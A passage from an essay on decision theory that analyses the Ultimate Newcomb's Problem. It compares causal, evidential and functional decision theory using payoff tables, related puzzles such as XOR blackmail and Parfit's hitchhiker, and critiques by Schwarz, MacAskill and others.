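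*The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* explored much the same idea in 2013. The player passes a sign announcing an independent scenario, and Omega promises not to use the player's reasoning here when simulating them for other problems. The poster explained in the comments that Omega simulates a huge number of people and puts the question only to those whose predicted choice fits the number 1033. The poster thought two-boxing was right in this case. A commenter answered that one-boxers would still earn more, because they would see matching numbers less often. The poster objected that in this version the numbers match in every round.

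Whether two-boxing pays in a game like this depends on what Omicron does on the days without one. Suppose Omicron draws a number every day, and Omega offers a game only if that number fits its prediction. A one-boxer then plays on days with a prime, and a two-boxer on days with a composite. Their average earnings per day are:

| | One-boxer | Two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Omicron pays only on days with a game | $1,000,000(1 − p) | $2,001,000p |
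| The same, if p = 0.5 | $500,000 | $1,000,500 |
| Omicron pays on every composite day | $1,000,000(1 + p) | $2,001,000p |
| The same, if p = 0.5 | $1,500,000 | $1,000,500 |

The two-boxer earns the same whether or not Omicron pays on days without a game, because the two-boxer plays on every day that Omicron could pay. The one-boxer never plays on those days, so gets Omicron's $2 million only if Omicron pays without a game. If Omicron pays only when there is a game, two-boxing earns more whenever more than about a third of Omicron's numbers are composite. If Omicron also pays without one, one-boxing earns more unless over 99.9% of the numbers are composite, in which case the one-boxer hardly ever plays.

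The result is similar if Omega keeps returning until each player has had exactly one game. If Omicron pays only on the day of the game, a two-boxer gets $2,001,000 and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. If Omicron pays every day its number is composite, its payments over any long period are the same for both players, and the choice only affects whether the game with Omega adds $1,000,000 or $1,000. Soares's wording suggests that Omicron pays on all such days, because it picks a number "at random each day" and his description doesn't make its payment depend on a game with Omega.

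## Whether the result favours functional decision theory

FDT's higher average earnings would add little to the case for it if it also earned more in simpler problems. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of artificial agents, raised this in the comments on *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, asking what was special about the problem compared with the transparent Newcomb problem "with noise", where CDT and EDT also fail. The reply confirmed that the three theories divide the same way there, but didn't explain what the new problem adds.

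### The transparent Newcomb problem

In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, the player can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the big box only if it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If both are full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and neither choice is evidence about money the player can already see. An EDT agent therefore two-boxes, as a CDT agent does.

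The "noise" is a small chance that the predictor makes a mistake. Without it, an agent that saw a full box could be certain that it would one-box, so EDT could not compare one-boxing with two-boxing.

An FDT agent compares two policies for what to do when it sees that the big box is full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if the big one were empty. One-boxing when the big box is full then earns 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average. Two-boxing earns 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the FDT agent one-boxes.

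Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both advise against it. The driver foresees this and leaves followers of either theory to die. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect that the framing explains the difference, since death in the desert is vivid and the driver has saved the traveller's life.

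Their paper has another such case, "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has a program that, once run, will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and runs the program only on people who will pay. The blackmailer therefore targets CDT and EDT agents, who would pay, but not FDT agents, who would refuse.

Soares called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem a "rare" case of CDT and EDT agreeing against FDT. "Rare" seems too strong, since his earlier paper contains three other such cases. How the two theories come to agree is more unusual.

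### Two mistakes in one problem

The termite letter described earlier is XOR blackmail, a puzzle by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", because the letter arrives only if exactly one of two conditions holds. An EDT agent pays the blackmailer and a CDT agent doesn't. If FDT's advice is right, EDT's mistake in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem could be the one it makes in XOR blackmail or the one it makes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

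If we test the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem by emptying the small box, it belongs with XOR blackmail rather than the transparent problem. In the transparent problem, an EDT agent would then be indifferent between the two choices, because the extra $1,000 was its only reason to two-box. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, it would still favour two-boxing by $998,000. In XOR blackmail, the $1,000 is a reason not to pay, and an EDT agent still pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites.

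The two problems also work in the same way. Whether the letter arrives depends on the termites and the predicted response, and whether the numbers match depends on Omicron's number and Omega's prediction. In each case neither factor influences the other, but someone who has seen the result can infer one from the other. Statisticians call this collider bias. It makes paying look like evidence of a clean house, and two-boxing look like evidence of a lottery win.

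In the transparent problem, by contrast, the observation removes a correlation. Before the player looks, one-boxing is good evidence that the big box is full. Afterwards it is not, so EDT no longer has a reason to one-box.

In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, a CDT agent two-boxes whatever numbers it sees, just as it does in Newcomb's original problem. If two-boxing is a mistake, the mistake doesn't depend on the numbers matching.

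| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two-box | one-box | one-box |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | two-box | two-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Ultimate Newcomb, numbers match | two-box | two-box | one-box |

This suggests an answer to Kosoy. The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem combines Newcomb's problem, where CDT agents do poorly, with XOR blackmail, where EDT agents do poorly. In the combined problem, CDT and EDT recommend the same act for different reasons, whereas in the transparent problem both recommend two-boxing for the same $1,000.

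The combination also blocks a standard defence of EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so EDT can recommend smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this "tickle defence" fails in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays even with perfect knowledge of itself. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, the defence wouldn't change EDT's advice even if it worked, because an EDT agent whose choice gave no evidence about the number would still two-box for the extra $1,000.

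### Three ways to keep score

Whether two-boxing on a match is a mistake at all depends on which players one compares. If Omega never errs, the options are:

| Theory that favours this comparison | Who is compared | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | a one-boxer and a two-boxer facing the same number | the two-boxer, by $1,000 |
| EDT | one-boxers and two-boxers who see a match | the two-boxers, by $1,001,000 |
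| FDT | players with either policy for a match, over all rounds | the one-boxers, by $999,000 for each composite that Omega would copy for a two-boxer |

Each theory does best when judged by its own method of comparison. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint about the claim that FDT "gets the most utility" in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). CDT's supporters think that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's supporters who accept the standard analysis of the smoking lesion problem think that not smoking has the higher expected utility there. The two sides disagree about what "expected utility" should mean, so comparing earnings can't settle the dispute until they agree on how to measure earnings.

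### The case for judging policies

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for choosing as one would have wanted to choose before making the observation. The arguments concern the transparent Newcomb problem but also apply here, though they are not equally strong against CDT and EDT.

The first concerns precommitment. CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box on a match if they could do so before Omega made its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if making such a commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. They add that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises agents to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

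Another argument is that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, an EDT agent that didn't know Omicron's number would one-box and earn as much as an FDT agent, so it would pay not to see the number. If Omega matches whenever it can and half of Omicron's numbers are composite, not seeing the number is worth $499,500 a round. If matches are as rare as in Yudkowsky's version, it is worth about $333. A CDT agent would pay nothing to avoid seeing the number, because it two-boxes either way. This argument therefore counts against EDT but not CDT.

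The argument from utility is that followers of FDT get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares say this gives the other two arguments their force. They ask whether a parent who knew the "correct" theory of rationality should have to hide the textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopted the theory and did worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best in every problem, since someone could punish followers of FDT. Their claim covers "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem seems to pass this test, because Omega responds to predicted choices and not to the theory behind them. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and critics don't accept the informal one. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that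 a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

### The case for judging the act

Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. His main disagreement is about what a person can choose. He writes that for someone who has received a blackmail letter, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." By the same reasoning, a player who sees matching numbers can't choose to have seen different ones.

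Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He proposes instead comparing the theories' results over many kinds of problem, without asking how the agent got into each one. On that test, the problem starts with the match already in place, and a CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more than an FDT agent facing the same number. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is better.

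He also doubts that the average earnings matter much in practice. An engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail could build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak. That agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. The same is surely true of a game with Omega and Omicron.

MacAskill argues from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. His example, "Bomb", has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in Left because it predicted the agent would take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because agents who take Left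 almost never find a bomb there.

Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply directly to the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, because the player doesn't know whether the number is prime. But if the player learned whether it was, two-boxing would pay $1,000 more either way. Someone who accepts the principle will find it strange to one-box merely for lack of that information. FDT's advice is still much easier to accept here than in Bomb, because the agent gives up only $1,000 rather than its life.

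Abram Demski, another researcher associated with MIRI, replied to MacAskill that nobody should state a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it. He calls this the problem's "construction" and judges agents by how well they do across the whole construction. In Bomb, an agent with a policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem meets Demski's demand unusually well, since Yudkowsky's player has already played a few thousand rounds.

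MacAskill objected that judging choices by prior expectations means ignoring what one has learned. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found they prefer hummus, would still have to order avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on information, and "order whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value beforehand than "order avocado". A policy can also respond to a match, but two-boxing in response to one doesn't raise the policy's expected value.

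MacAskill suggests applying CDT separately to agents, dispositions and acts. Someone who does this in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem can say that it is best to be the kind of person who one-boxes when the numbers match, but that two-boxing is the right act once they have matched. They can accept every figure in Soares's comparison of earnings and still reject FDT's advice about the act. This view is probably the most serious obstacle to counting the earnings in FDT's favour.

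*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make FDT's advice more acceptable to such critics. It proposes a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone so committed would leave the $1,000 behind when the numbers match, out of loyalty to an earlier self, without claiming to affect Omega's past prediction. But the essay describes its subject as the study of how to make one's future self act irrationally, which concedes much of what Schwarz and MacAskill say about the act itself.

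### What depends on the choice?

Even someone who prefers to judge policies may doubt that FDT is a complete theory, because it still lacks a general method for working out what depends on the agent's output.

Schwarz thinks this problem is severe because FDT asks the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. Supposing that FDT's output in Newcomb's problem is other than it is therefore implies that the box is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people can sometimes notice when others are predicting them.

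The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem makes the difficulty easy to see, because the player's output on a match and the primality of 1033 are both mathematical facts. A player who may suppose that one is different needs a reason to hold the other fixed. If both changed together, FDT would give the same advice as EDT.

The wording of the problem supplies the reason: Omega's number depends on its prediction, while Omicron's is random.

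Schwarz also asks whether changing FDT's output in one problem would change its output in others. The answer doesn't matter here. If the player's responses to matching and differing numbers can change separately, one-boxing on a match is better, as Soares says. If they have to change together, the alternative to always one-boxing is always two-boxing, which costs $999,000 in every round.

MacAskill's objection is harder to dismiss. If Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people came from, without modelling anyone's reasoning. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks it implausible that the right choice should depend on the predictor's method.

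*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes this objection more precise. It imagines two predictors that always make the same predictions, one by looking for a gene and the other by running a simulation. FDT recommends two-boxing against the first and one-boxing against the second. The essay also argues that FDT gives no definite advice unless the predictor runs the player's exact algorithm, because nobody has explained how a change in one algorithm would affect a different one.

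On the other side, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the player's choice and the prediction depend on the same procedure. Critics ask when that condition holds. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares says how Omega makes its predictions. But Omega is right 99.9% of the time even in the rare rounds where the numbers match, and it is hard to see how it could be that accurate without some model of how the player reasons.

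Demski points to updateless decision theory (UDT), a related theory that avoids much of the difficulty. UDT tells an agent to follow the policy with the highest expected value according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. For a single player in a fully specified game, this doesn't require supposing anything mathematically false. Given Omega's rule, the calculation of average earnings shows that no policy beats always one-boxing, which is enough for UDT to endorse it.

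An EDT agent that chose its policy before seeing the numbers would also one-box. The problem is therefore better evidence for choosing policies in advance than for FDT's account of what depends on the agent's procedure, which distinguishes it from other theories that choose policies in advance.

### Two papers from 2026

Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in every concrete version of Newcomb's problem. He thinks it is rational to two-box against a realistic predictor, which would use statistical patterns and be only moderately accurate. He thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only if it simulated the player's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated player is conscious too, and no player can tell whether they are the real one. The simulated player's choice causes the prediction, so CDT recommends one-boxing.

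In the version of the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem with 1,500 primes and 1,500 composites, a real match occurs only about once in 3,000 rounds. If Omega simulates the player's response to every number in each round, however, one simulated player sees a match every round. Neal's argument then implies that a player who sees a match is almost certainly in the simulation.

If simulated players care about what the real player earns, they should one-box, because two-boxing would allow Omega to copy a composite. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth about $333 in expectation, while the extra $1,000 is worth only about 33 cents, given the chance of being the real player. CDT would therefore recommend one-boxing, as FDT does, and Soares's claim that a CDT agent two-boxes in this problem would no longer hold.

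In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) is closer to Schwarz and MacAskill in complaining that authors call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes measuring the average result if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow a given theory. When agents' beliefs are accurate and a theory affects results only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure. A new theory, "personal decision theory", does at least as well as any other. Under it, agents maximise their own expected payoff from an act instead of the average payoff across a population.

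Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT does better if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points.

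FDT comes up only in a footnote of Sjölander's paper, but his result extends easily to the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. Omicron pays every population equally often, so its $2 million cancels out. A population of one-boxing FDT agents earns more than a population of CDT agents if switching theories changes the probability of Omega's prediction by more than 0.001. If Omega modelled the players' reasoning, the change would easily exceed 0.001. If Omega went by nationality, it would not respond to the switch, and one-boxing would cost each player $1,000. By Sjölander's measure, FDT gives the right advice in both cases, provided that its followers know which kind of Omega they face.
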